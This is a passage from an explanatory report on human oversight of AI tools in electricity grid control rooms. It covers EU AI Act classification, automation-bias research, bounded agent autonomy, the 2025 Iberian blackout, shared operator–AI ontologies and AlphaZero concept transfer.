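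Some TSOs develop their own tools. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, asked the Commission to confirm whether such a company is both provider and deployer. The definitions suggest that it is, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A TSO that develops its own high-risk tool would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it. Eurelectric also worried about having to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this requirement does not cover critical infrastructure.

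### When a grid tool is a "safety component"

Article 14 applies to a grid tool only if the tool is high-risk. The relevant category in Annex III of the Act covers AI systems meant to be used as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency or automation, but the next still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose.

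The provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A provider that advertises a switching tool as a way to prevent blackouts will therefore find it harder to argue that the tool only saves money.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft interprets the high-risk category for critical infrastructure narrowly. To qualify, a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting situations that may lead directly to physical harm or by limiting that harm. Supportive, informational and optimising tools are excluded. The company using the system must also have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate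 directive, so the same software could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes two examples that are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects them "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it then only enriches the decision. A TSO could describe most alarm tools either way.

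In another example, software warns the control room of a coming outage. The Commission puts this software outside the category because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself. The Commission reasons that a wrong warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not failures to warn, which were the danger in Ohio in 2003.

The table applies the amended Act and the draft guidelines to four kinds of tool. The classifications are interpretations of these texts, and a regulator or court could classify the tools differently.

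| Tool | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Probably not | Other systems handle safety |
| Day-ahead list of switching plans, such as GridOptions | Probably not | Operators choose a plan, with time to check it in the usual simulator |
| Alarm tool that operators depend on in real time | Unclear | The Commission's examples point both ways |
| Agent that switches by itself after a line fails | Probably | It limits the harm directly, and a wrong action could overload other lines |

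Protective equipment disconnects overloaded lines whatever the agent does, and a provider could contest the last row on that basis. But disconnecting one line can overload others, as it did in Ohio, so this protection does not replace the right remedy.

The advisory tool is harder to classify than the table suggests. Suppose a line has failed, the operator has 15 minutes to act, and the tool recommends a switching action that would overload a neighbouring line. If the operator has no time to check the recommendation, a malfunction in the tool could endanger people almost as directly as one in the agent. The amended Act has no exception for systems that act only through a person, although the draft guidelines come close to creating one.

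The Commission treats the operator's presence as a reason not to class an advisory tool as high-risk, and only high-risk tools have to meet Article 14. The operator whose presence helps exempt the tool therefore has no legal right to an interface that allows proper oversight. This does little harm if operators reliably catch bad advice, but if they don't, the law has exempted the tools that most depend on their oversight.

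### Dates, and tools already in use

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the July amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including those for electricity. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as lifts, have until 2 August 2028. Article 14 therefore does not yet bind any grid tool in December 2026.

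The oversight duty may not bind some tools until years after December 2027. McCann FitzGerald says that systems in use before then stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Under the amending regulation, if a company has put one unit of a system into service before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case, but it is uncertain whether a state-owned company such as TenneT counts as one.

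Whether an agent that learns keeps its exemption depends largely on what counts as a change of design. Retraining on last month's corrections does not alter the software's architecture, but it can change which actions the agent recommends. TSOs would have a reason to stop improving old agents if every retraining ended the exemption, but if none did, an agent could come to behave quite differently without ever having to meet the new requirements.

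The Act requires every company that uses AI, even as an advisory tool, to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of how to use such systems and what can go wrong. The amendments softened this duty too, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. For a tool like GridOptions, this may be the only duty in the Act that concerns the operator's competence. A TSO that wants its operators to practise rejecting bad plans will have to arrange this itself.

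### The North American approach

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, has no equivalent of the high-risk category. It has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but the paper is only advisory.

NERC's binding standards concern people and results. Companies must staff their real-time desks with certified operators and train them, and a transmission operator must make sure someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. These duties apply whether the company uses AI, older software or neither. Anyone who broke a limit by relying on a bad recommendation would still be responsible.

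This avoids arguments about what counts as a safety component, and a tool isn't exempt just because it is advisory. But the standards put the burden on the utility and its staff. They don't require the vendor to explain the tool's limits or provide a way to stop it. A NERC-certified operator may therefore be clearly responsible for a decision while having a poor understanding of how the software arrived at it.

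### Do people notice bad advice?

Both systems of rules work only if operators can tell good advice from bad. There is little direct evidence from power grids on whether they can. TenneT's usability test of GridOptions included no bad plans, and AI4REALNET has not yet published results from its trials with operators. Most of what is known comes from other fields.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task that involved responding to events shown on their instruments. Some had an automatic aid that pointed out events and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about two thirds of the responses followed the aid.

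The first of these results is relevant to the Commission's example of outage warnings. A warning tool can make people worse at noticing what it misses, even if its errors do not directly cause outages.

A simulated process plant is a closer match to a control room. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run one with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers compared the measurements participants looked at before accepting a diagnosis with those needed to verify it, and found that participants checked too few. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed it, and they had generally checked the least.

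Participants who had seen the software fail during training checked more afterwards than the others did, though still not completely. This suggests that a TSO could cheaply improve checking by including wrong recommendations in simulator training. Telling operators that the software can fail is likely to help less than letting them experience a failure.

These participants were not professionals, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms.

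| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group did more than twice as well as the beginners, but they still got most of those cases wrong, even without a 15-minute deadline.

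The general tendency probably carries over to grid operators, since it appears in both students and experts and on very different tasks, but the percentages do not. Rating a mammogram is a matter of judgement, while a grid operator can simulate a proposed action and see whether it overloads a line. Operators also know their own grid well and work with colleagues who may object. However, these advantages depend on operators running the simulation and looking at the result, and Bahner and colleagues' participants also had a way to check. Operators also meet bad advice less often than people in experiments do, and they have little reason to keep checking an assistant that is wrong once in 500 recommendations.

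### Explanations and familiar advice

Designers often hope that operators will find advice easier to judge if it comes with an explanation or matches their own style. Researchers have tested both ideas with air traffic controllers, who, like grid operators, are licensed, work under time pressure and have their own ways of solving problems.

In an earlier European project, MUFASA, researchers recorded how 16 experienced controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. They later showed the controllers similar traffic with advice that supposedly came from a computer. The advice was actually either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, but they still rejected some of them, apparently because they thought a machine had produced them or because they would have acted differently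 that day.

MAHALO, which ran from 2020 to 2022, replaced the recordings with machine learning. Its researchers asked whether it is better for AI advice to resemble the controller's own behaviour or to be easy to understand. They trained models on controllers' solutions, then varied the advice and the display in simulator trials with professional controllers. The advice followed the individual controller's style, the group's style, or a solution optimised without regard to style. The display showed the advised course alone, with a diagram of the conflict, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

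Neither personal advice nor fuller explanation was better in every case, and controllers responded differently. That should discourage TSOs from treating an explanation panel as proof that they have met the requirement for interpretable output.

Acceptance is also the wrong thing to maximise, because operators may accept more bad recommendations as well as more good ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them bad. When the recommendations are in a neutral style, operators accept 70 of the 90 good ones and 4 of the 10 bad ones. When the recommendations match the operators' own style, they accept 85 good ones and 8 bad ones. A developer might report the rise in acceptance from 74% to 93% as greater trust, even though the number of bad actions on the grid has doubled. MUFASA shows that familiar advice is easier to accept, but researchers have to include advice that is familiar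 and wrong to find out whether it is also easier to judge.

### An operator with AI, compared with AI alone

Even if operators miss some bad advice, the two together might do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as an effect size, g, which is roughly

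g = (average of one condition − average of the other) / standard deviation.

People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). This loss was clear in tasks that involved making decisions. In tasks that involved creating something, such as text, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but there were too few studies to be sure.

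Adding the AI improved results where people outperformed it (g = 0.46), but adding people worsened results where the AI outperformed them (g = −0.54). This is likely because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI, while people who are worse at it override good advice and accept bad advice. Explanations made no clear difference to the results.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 44 doctors trained in AI received advice from a language model on written cases. For one group, the advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice. Training in AI, which is roughly what the Act's literacy clause promotes, did not fully protect the doctors from erroneous advice.

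If agents become better than operators at choosing switching actions, these results imply that operators who check every action will lower the average quality of decisions. TSOs may still be right to keep them, because operators could prevent the most serious errors. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong, two of which would cause a blackout. Operators correct 30 of the 50, including both dangerous ones, but they also replace 60 good decisions with slightly more expensive ones. Total errors rise from 50 to 80, so operators would appear harmful in a study that only counted errors. But a TSO would accept those 60 worse decisions to avoid two blackouts.

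That example assumes that operators catch the dangerous errors in particular. They might, because an action that would cut off a city should look alarming. But the experiments in the meta-analysis mostly treated all errors alike, so they provide little evidence either way. Article 14 is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and rights, and a trial designed around that aim would score each decision by its consequences.

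### When many companies use AI

All of these experiments concern one person and one system. On a real grid, many companies make decisions that affect one another, and an AI that helps each of them could still harm the grid as a whole. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, simulated this by adapting a model in which power producers choose how much to generate and "load aggregators", companies that manage consumption for groups of customers, choose how much to consume. The paper calls these companies operators, but they are market participants, not control-room staff.

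Each company tries to maximise its own payoff, which includes a large penalty if production and consumption do not match. At every step, the model selects one company at random to revise its choice. The probability that it picks action a is

P(a) = e^(T·u(a)) / Σ e^(T·u(b)),

where u(a) is the payoff from action a, the sum runs over every action b that the company can consider, and T determines how strongly it favours the best one. With a high T, it nearly always picks the best. With a lower one, it sometimes makes a poor choice.

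In the main test, companies with AI could consider every action, while the others could consider only those close to what they were already doing. Tapia and colleagues varied the number of AI users from one company of each type to twelve of each, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for every setting. With few AI users, overall performance rose and stayed high. With more, it rose faster, but in a growing number of runs it then fell to a much lower level and stayed there.

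The researchers attribute the drop to the size of the mistakes. A company limited to small changes can make only small errors, and the next company can compensate for them. A company with AI chooses from a much wider range of actions and occasionally picks a bad one, which companies limited to small changes can't undo quickly.

An invented example shows how a rare error can become likely as more companies use AI. Suppose 24 companies revise their choices 1,000 times in total, split equally, and each revision by a company using AI has a 0.1% chance of a 300 MW mistake. If two companies use AI, they make about 83 of the revisions, and the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁸³, or about 8%. If all 24 use it, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company restricted to steps of 10 MW would need 30 turns to correct a 300 MW mistake.

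When the researchers limited the AI users to small changes too, the runs settled at a stable level instead of collapsing. Letting AI users decide faster, giving them better communication links or strengthening their preference for the best action did not cause the same decline.

This is weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of the model they started from, and they stress that their findings apply to one algorithm. Their model represents AI only as a wider menu of options. A real AI tool might make fewer bad choices from a wide menu, but the errors in the model come from a built-in element of chance. The model also has no TSO to check the combined plans against the N-1 rule.

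In the simulation, companies without AI simply have fewer actions available. The simulation does not model whether operators understand events, although RAND writes in a popular account of the work that operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the unexpected moves. Both the account and the paper recommend human oversight, but the model contains no overseers, so it cannot show that they would help. It does support limiting how much an automated system may change at once.

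### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

Even an attentive operator needs time to act, and operators had very little during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes the official description of the blackout as the most severe in the European power system in more than 20 years. AI was not among the causes. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026.

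According to ENTSO-E (2026), many factors interacted, including oscillations (rhythmic swings in power and voltage), gaps in voltage control, and power plants in Spain that rapidly cut their output or disconnected. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel gave particular weight to the system's inability to control excessive voltage. When voltage is too high, equipment disconnects to avoid damage. If that equipment was helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further and more equipment disconnects.

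The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the first power plants disconnected at 12:32 and that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all of the demand in both countries. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Mussi and colleagues give a formula for the last time to decide. If the deadline is 90 seconds after the first disconnection and a manual action takes five minutes, the result is 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 minutes. An operator would have had to start the right action three and a half minutes before the first disconnection, so even perfect advice from an assistant at 12:32 would have come too late.

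Operators had more time earlier, as the panel's timeline includes two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. They responded by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain, which calmed the oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage. Half an hour is long enough for an operator to ask an assistant how a proposed action would affect the voltage, if the assistant can calculate it. GridOptions, for example, does not include voltage among its objectives. An assistant limited to line loads could have recommended the same reconnections without warning about their effect on voltage.

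### Overseeing decisions that nobody has time to approve

An operator cannot meaningfully approve a decision that has to take effect within seconds. Protective relays already disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second, and nobody expects a person to confirm each disconnection. Instead, engineers choose and test the relays' settings in advance and study the records afterwards. People could oversee a learned agent in the same way. This would be compatible with the wording of Article 14, which allows oversight measures to vary with a system's autonomy and context of use.

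| Time available | Example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Starting a power plant by 16:00 | Compare options and question the forecast |
| 15 minutes | Switching after a line fails | Check a prepared action |
| 90 seconds | The Iberian cascade | Perhaps trigger a plan agreed beforehand |
| Under a second | A relay disconnecting a faulty line | Set the rules in advance and review the result |

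A TSO can set limits beforehand on what the agent may do alone. For example, it could let the agent use only 200 switching actions that operators have studied, move no more than 100 MW at a time, and act only if a simulation shows that the grid would still satisfy the N-1 rule. The RAND simulations give some support for limiting how much power the agent may move at a time. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for railways, in which a highly automated system reschedules trains while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities and delay thresholds.

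Someone still has to choose the limits well. In an unusual emergency, the one action that would save the grid may fall outside them because it is the 201st or requires 150 MW. Wider limits let the agent help in more emergencies but also do more damage when it is wrong. Operators and engineers can weigh that trade-off in advance with a simulator, which is a better use of their judgement than asking them to approve or reject an action with 20 seconds left.

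**Automatic fallback** determines what happens when the agent fails or reaches its limits. The Act calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This is harder for a grid than for a machine that is safe when it stands still, because the grid keeps running after the agent stops. If an operator interrupts the agent between two switching steps, the grid could be in a worse condition than it was before the first step or would be after the second. The agent therefore needs a rule for finishing or reversing what it has begun, and another program or a person has to take over the task.

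A fallback works only against the failures its designers anticipated. In Spain and Portugal, automatic defence plans disconnected customers as the frequency fell, but they could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers is the standard response to a shortage of power, but it also tends to raise the voltage, and the problem in this case was high voltage.

Reviewing decisions afterwards lets people judge them at their own pace. Reviewers can replay an action in a simulator, compare it with the alternatives and tighten the agent's limits if necessary. They should include cases in which the agent did nothing, because a list of its actions doesn't show the ones it missed.

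Even an error-free record gives limited assurance. If reviewers examine n independent decisions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. An agent that acts ten times a day makes 300 decisions in a month, so a month without errors would support a rate below about 1%. With four serious emergencies a year, it would take 75 years to get the same assurance about emergencies, so most of that evidence will have to come from simulators.

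The Act also has rules on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the authorities, including any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Spain had its power back in 16 hours, so a lawyer could argue that even a national blackout is reversible, although it would still be reportable if it caused deaths, serious injuries or serious damage to property. Near misses are even further from the definition. An agent that overloads a line for ten minutes before an operator steps in causes no lasting disruption, yet other TSOs would learn the most from such cases about whether oversight works.

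## Whether operators and AI need a shared ontology

TSOs could learn more from one another's near misses if they all described them in the same terms. Similarly, within a control room, the operator has to know what the AI's labels refer to, and the AI has to interpret the operator's requests correctly. One solution is a shared ontology, an explicit set of categories and relations that both use to describe the grid, its problems and the possible actions. Alternatives include a good diagram, a short conversation and a trained translator.

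### Two meanings of "secure"

In the three-line example, losing one line would raise the load on the other two from 80% to 120% of their rating, or 600 MW each. The TSO permits this overload for 20 minutes, and the switching takes 5. A learned agent might label this grid "insecure" and recommend redispatch at €10,000 an hour, while the operator considers the grid secure and sees no reason to pay.

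Both have calculated the flows correctly, but they apply different tests:

- **Agent:** The grid is secure if no line would exceed 100% of its rating after any single failure.
- **Operator:** The grid is also secure if a line would reach up to 120%, as long as a remedy can bring it back to 100% within 20 minutes.

The European definition of the normal state is closer to the operator's test because it takes available remedial actions into account. The agent's test is stricter and would suit a TSO that doubted it could switch in time.

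An operator who doesn't know about the difference might pay for redispatch unnecessarily. The opposite mismatch, in which the agent uses the looser test and the operator assumes the stricter one, is more dangerous because the operator would take "secure" to mean there was nothing to prepare. After a failure, they would have 15 minutes to find and check a switching action that the agent's label depended on.

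TenneT's GridOptions shows the highest load after a failure, which would be 120% here, instead of using the word, so operators can apply their own test. But an assistant that ranks tasks or filters out unsafe actions has to apply a test itself, and operators need to know which one.

### What the two sides could share

| What they share | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both use the same words | Both use "secure", with different tests behind it |
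| Data model | Both store facts in the same format | Both have the same record that line 2 may carry 500 MW indefinitely and 600 MW for 20 minutes |
| Ontology | Both use the same explicit categories and relations | "Secure" has one written definition, which refers to failures, limits, remedies and lead times |
| Similar inner representations | Both group situations in similar ways, with or without words | The agent's internal numbers are alike for all the situations an operator would handle by switching |

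The operator and the agent could share a vocabulary and a data model and still disagree about redispatch. They could also group situations the same way but label the groups differently.

The operator's test of whether the grid is secure shows why a complete ontology takes so much work. The test depends on whether a remedy exists, so the ontology needs a category for remedies. A remedy works only if the circuit breakers do, so the ontology also needs to include the condition of the breakers. Otherwise, the software will label the grid secure even when a faulty breaker prevents the switching that the remedy requires.

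### The case for writing the categories down

RTE argues that an operator and an AI can interpret the same situation differently because each relies on its own learned picture of the grid, whereas a person's fast and slow thinking work together in one brain. Marot and colleagues conclude that operators and AI need to share reference representations "in some form". They admit that this is hard, since even people often attach different meanings to common words.

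The argument supports a shared representation, which could be as simple as a task on a hypervision screen, but it doesn't establish that operators and AI need a full ontology. However, Marot and colleagues cite aviation, where ontologies describe tasks in finer detail and give people a clearer framework for coordinating.

In *Symbolic AI for crew assistance*, Dargent and Girod (2022) of Dassault Aviation, one of CAB's partners, explain how an ontology could help an assistant. Software can search an ontology and reason about its contents. If a pilot asks for the nearest airport where the aircraft could land, the software can combine an ontology of airports and runways with one of weather. A grid operator might similarly ask which switching actions could relieve line 2 before 18:00 without affecting a maintenance crew.

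Dargent and Girod add that an ontology needs less training data than a learned language system, and that developers can add terms without retraining. This argument was stronger in 2022, before language models could handle so much specialised language. But even CAISO's Genie relies on a dictionary of local terms.

Air traffic control has gone further than power grids in recording the meaning of what people say. Controllers give pilots instructions by voice, so other software can't access their content. DLR's *Ontology for Air Traffic Control Command Annotation* (2025), now in its third version, sets out how to record the meaning of these commands so that speech-recognition systems can pass it to that software. An ontology suits air traffic control better than grid operation because controllers give a limited range of commands, while a grid operator might ask an assistant almost anything.

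Power companies already share many definitions through the Common Information Model (CIM), an international standard for describing power systems. The CIM defines classes of equipment, such as lines, breakers and substations, and the ways they connect. European TSOs use a version of it to exchange models of their grids. A CIM file can give a line several limits, each with its permitted duration, so it can hold both the 500 MW and 600 MW limits in the example. Newer European extensions also cover failures and remedial actions.

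Like an ontology, the CIM defines categories and relations. It ensures that two programs reading the same CIM file refer to the same line and the same limits, which prevents many misunderstandings. But the programs can still apply different tests for "secure".

Written definitions are also useful to people who were not in the control room. Mussi and colleagues note that managers and regulators may need to understand an AI model's decisions, for example after an accident. If the log records each "insecure" label with the definition in force at the time, an investigator can find every case in which the TSO paid for redispatch to avoid a load between 100% and 120%. A diagram or conversation may have made the meaning clear to the operator, but it helps an investigator only if someone recorded it.

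### How CAB's partners arrived at "event"

The team behind CAB, the project to build one assistant for four industries, had to agree on terms before it could design the software. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues describe how the team compared each company's terms for an unexpected situation that needs the operator to step in, and for the response to it.

| Company | Unexpected situation | Response |
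|---|---|---|
| RTE | Constraint | "Parade" (French for a parry) |
| SNCF | Incident | Procedure, or replanning |
| Dassault Aviation | Failure | Procedure, or "unwinding" |
| Orange | Incident | None listed |
| **CAB's shared term** | **Event** | **Solution** |

The team added other concepts in the same way and adopted the resulting taxonomy, which it describes as a common language, for all four settings. The shared taxonomy made a generic platform possible, since the same code can display an "event" whether it concerns a power line or an aircraft engine.

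The merger also removed some distinctions. An engine failure has already happened, but a constraint on the grid may be only a forecast. In the three-line example, the overload will occur only if a line fails, and that failure would be an event. Software that stores both the failure and the overload as "events" needs extra fields to record whether each has happened and which would cause the other. Otherwise the screen might list them as two unrelated problems.

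The shared term "solution" also covers different kinds of response. A grid operator chooses among several possible remedies, whereas a pilot with a failed engine normally follows a prescribed procedure. The team later restored this distinction by separating procedure recommendations from solution recommendations.

A team can avoid most of this loss by keeping the old words as subtypes. "Constraint" and "failure" would both be kinds of event, so the shared screen could treat them alike while the grid software applied rules specific to constraints. The team would then have more categories to maintain.

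CAB's ontology has a narrower role than the taxonomy because only the knowledge module, which answers operators' questions, uses it. The recommendations come from machine learning and need not follow the ontology's categories, so an operator could get an answer based on one meaning of "secure" and a recommendation based on another.

A single assistant can use two different ontologies. Dargent and Girod expect the one that interprets a pilot's words to be simpler than the one that reasons about the flight, so the software has to convert requests from the first to the second. They also describe CAB's plan for the assistant to update its stored knowledge from its exchanges with the user. On a grid, the assistant should update its record of a breaker as soon as an operator reports it as unreliable, but it should change its definition of "secure" only after a formal decision. Otherwise, each shift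 could end up with its own definition.

### Showing the limits instead

Ecological Interface Design might make the argument about a shared ontology unnecessary. Jens Rasmussen, who also devised the decision ladder, developed this approach with Kim Vicente. The designer starts with the limits the work imposes and makes them visible. Mussi and colleagues explain that these limits define a safe region for action, and that it initially doesn't matter whether a person or a machine acts.

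For the three lines, the physical limit behind the percentages is temperature. Suppose the air is at 25 °C, a line may safely reach 75 °C, and full load would eventually bring it to exactly that. Heating grows roughly with the square of the load. At 80%, the line settles at 25 + 50 × 0.8² = 57 °C. At 120%, it would eventually reach 25 + 50 × 1.2² = 97 °C, but it takes time to warm up. If a failure raises the load from 80% to 120%, the temperature after t minutes is about

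97 − 40 × e^(−t/33),

where the 33 minutes reflect how slowly this line heats. The line reaches 75 °C after about 20 minutes. If the operator starts the switching at once and it takes 5 minutes, the line gets no hotter than about 63 °C before the load falls to 100%.

A display could show this curve, the 75 °C limit and the time each remedy takes. The operator could then see that the switching would work in time, whatever label the agent used. The display could also show the effect of air temperature, which both definitions leave out. If the air were at 5 °C, the line would take more than an hour and a half to reach 75 °C, far longer than the 20 minutes in the TSO's rule. The rule would still apply, but the operator would know how much margin it contained.

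This approach works best when the limits are physical and the designers know which ones matter. The designers still choose what to draw, so they make some of the same decisions as people who design an ontology. A temperature display would not have shown the voltage problem in Spain and Portugal. Mussi and colleagues also include intentional limits, such as rules and goals, but these are harder to draw than a temperature. When several plans are safe, the display doesn't show why an agent selects one of them.

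The evidence from air traffic control is mixed. The conflict diagram in the MAHALO trials, which came from ecological interface design, brought no consistent advantage. Mussi and colleagues recommend combining ecological displays with the Joint Control Framework, which helps designers decide when to show each kind of information.

### Settling the meaning in conversation

People rarely agree on definitions before they talk. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people reach understanding during a conversation, a process they called grounding. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a question or an appropriate next step. They continue until both believe they understand each other well enough for their purpose.

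Grounding can create efficient terms that nobody planned. In a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, pairs of people had to arrange abstract figures in the same order without seeing each other's arrangement. They used about 41 words per figure in the first round but only about 8 by the sixth, because they had settled on short names they both understood.

An operator and an assistant could settle the meaning of "secure" in a similar way. The assistant reports that the grid is insecure and, when the operator asks why, replies that two lines would reach 120% loading after a failure. The operator answers that 120% is acceptable for 20 minutes because switching takes 5 minutes. The assistant then withdraws its recommendation to redispatch and adds the switching to the plan. The revised plan is better evidence of understanding than a reply of "understood", which a language model can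 produce without changing anything else.

With clarifying questions, nobody has to anticipate every misunderstanding. The questions would also work for a new battery or an unusual maintenance job that the ontology doesn't cover. RTE's proposal already includes such questions for ambiguous requests.

However, someone has to notice that a term needs clarifying. "Secure" is an ordinary word in a control room, so an operator may see no reason to ask about it. Conversation also takes time that an operator with a two-minute deadline may not have. And the next shift won't know what was agreed in the morning unless someone writes it down, and a written agreement starts to become a shared definition.

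An AI system can also combine conversation with an ontology. *A User-Centered Ontology for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for aviation, treats explanation as a dialogue in which users express their need for an explanation as a question. Its ontology describes what a good answer should contain. Users decide what to ask, and the ontology's fixed structure makes it possible to check whether the answer addresses the question.

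### Translating between different representations

A learned translator would let the agent use whatever representation produced the best actions while the operator saw familiar terms. Developers would collect situations that operators had labelled, record the agent's internal numbers for each, and train a small model to predict the operators' labels from those numbers. A TSO with different terms would need only a different translator.

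*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the internal numbers of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without ever seeing a human game. People and machines that work on the same problem can therefore arrive at partly similar representations. But a concept that researchers can read from the network may not determine its moves.

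A translator can also be accurate overall but wrong in the cases that matter most. Suppose operators label 1,000 situations as secure or insecure, and the two tests in the example give different answers in only 20 of them. A translator that repeated the agent's labels would be 98% accurate but wrong in all 20 cases where the operator needed a translation. Developers would have to test it separately on such cases, and a TSO may have few examples.

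### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A translator into human terms can't help if the AI has found a concept that people have no term for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to find such concepts and teach them to people.

AlphaZero represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the sequence of moves it preferred with weaker sequences it had considered. They looked for a list of weights, v, that gave the preferred sequence the higher score at every step:

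v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are AlphaZero's internal numbers for the preferred and weaker sequences. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Many lists could satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to set most weights to zero. They treated each such list as a candidate concept.

Next, they checked whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games, or better.

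Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
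| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2. The researchers never gave them a name or description for any concept. In one example, AlphaZero withdrew its queen from a promising attack and began moving its pieces to the other side of the board. The researchers describe the idea roughly as manoeuvres across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

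The result suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples alone. Schut and colleagues regard it only as a proof of concept because the study had just four players. They note that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied other strong moves by AlphaZero would have helped to rule this out. The researchers made that comparison only with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

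The study is also weaker evidence against a shared ontology than it first appears. The grandmasters needed no word for the new concept, but they already had the same pieces, legal moves and definition of winning as AlphaZero.

### From the chessboard to the grid

Running a grid resembles chess in that both involve long sequences of actions, and a move that looks bad now may prove useful later. An agent might split a substation in the morning, slightly raising the load on one line, to make a better arrangement possible in the evening. Operators could study such plans in a simulator, much as grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. Operators make little use of this kind of switching, so it is a promising place to look for ideas they have missed.

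But Schut and colleagues chose chess for reasons that mostly don't apply to grids. People have recorded chess knowledge for centuries, while much of what operators know is local and unwritten. Chess has a rating for playing strength, whereas a grid plan involves trade-offs between cost, load and switching. Most importantly, chess programs have been stronger than people for decades, so a strange move by AlphaZero probably has a good reason behind it. A strange action by a grid agent may be an insight or a mistake.

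The rules of chess also stay the same, while a new power line can make a learned pattern useless. The grandmasters were the best players in the world and had time to analyse each position in depth. Ordinary operators on a busy shift would probably learn less, so any teaching of this kind belongs in training sessions.

### New words for machine concepts

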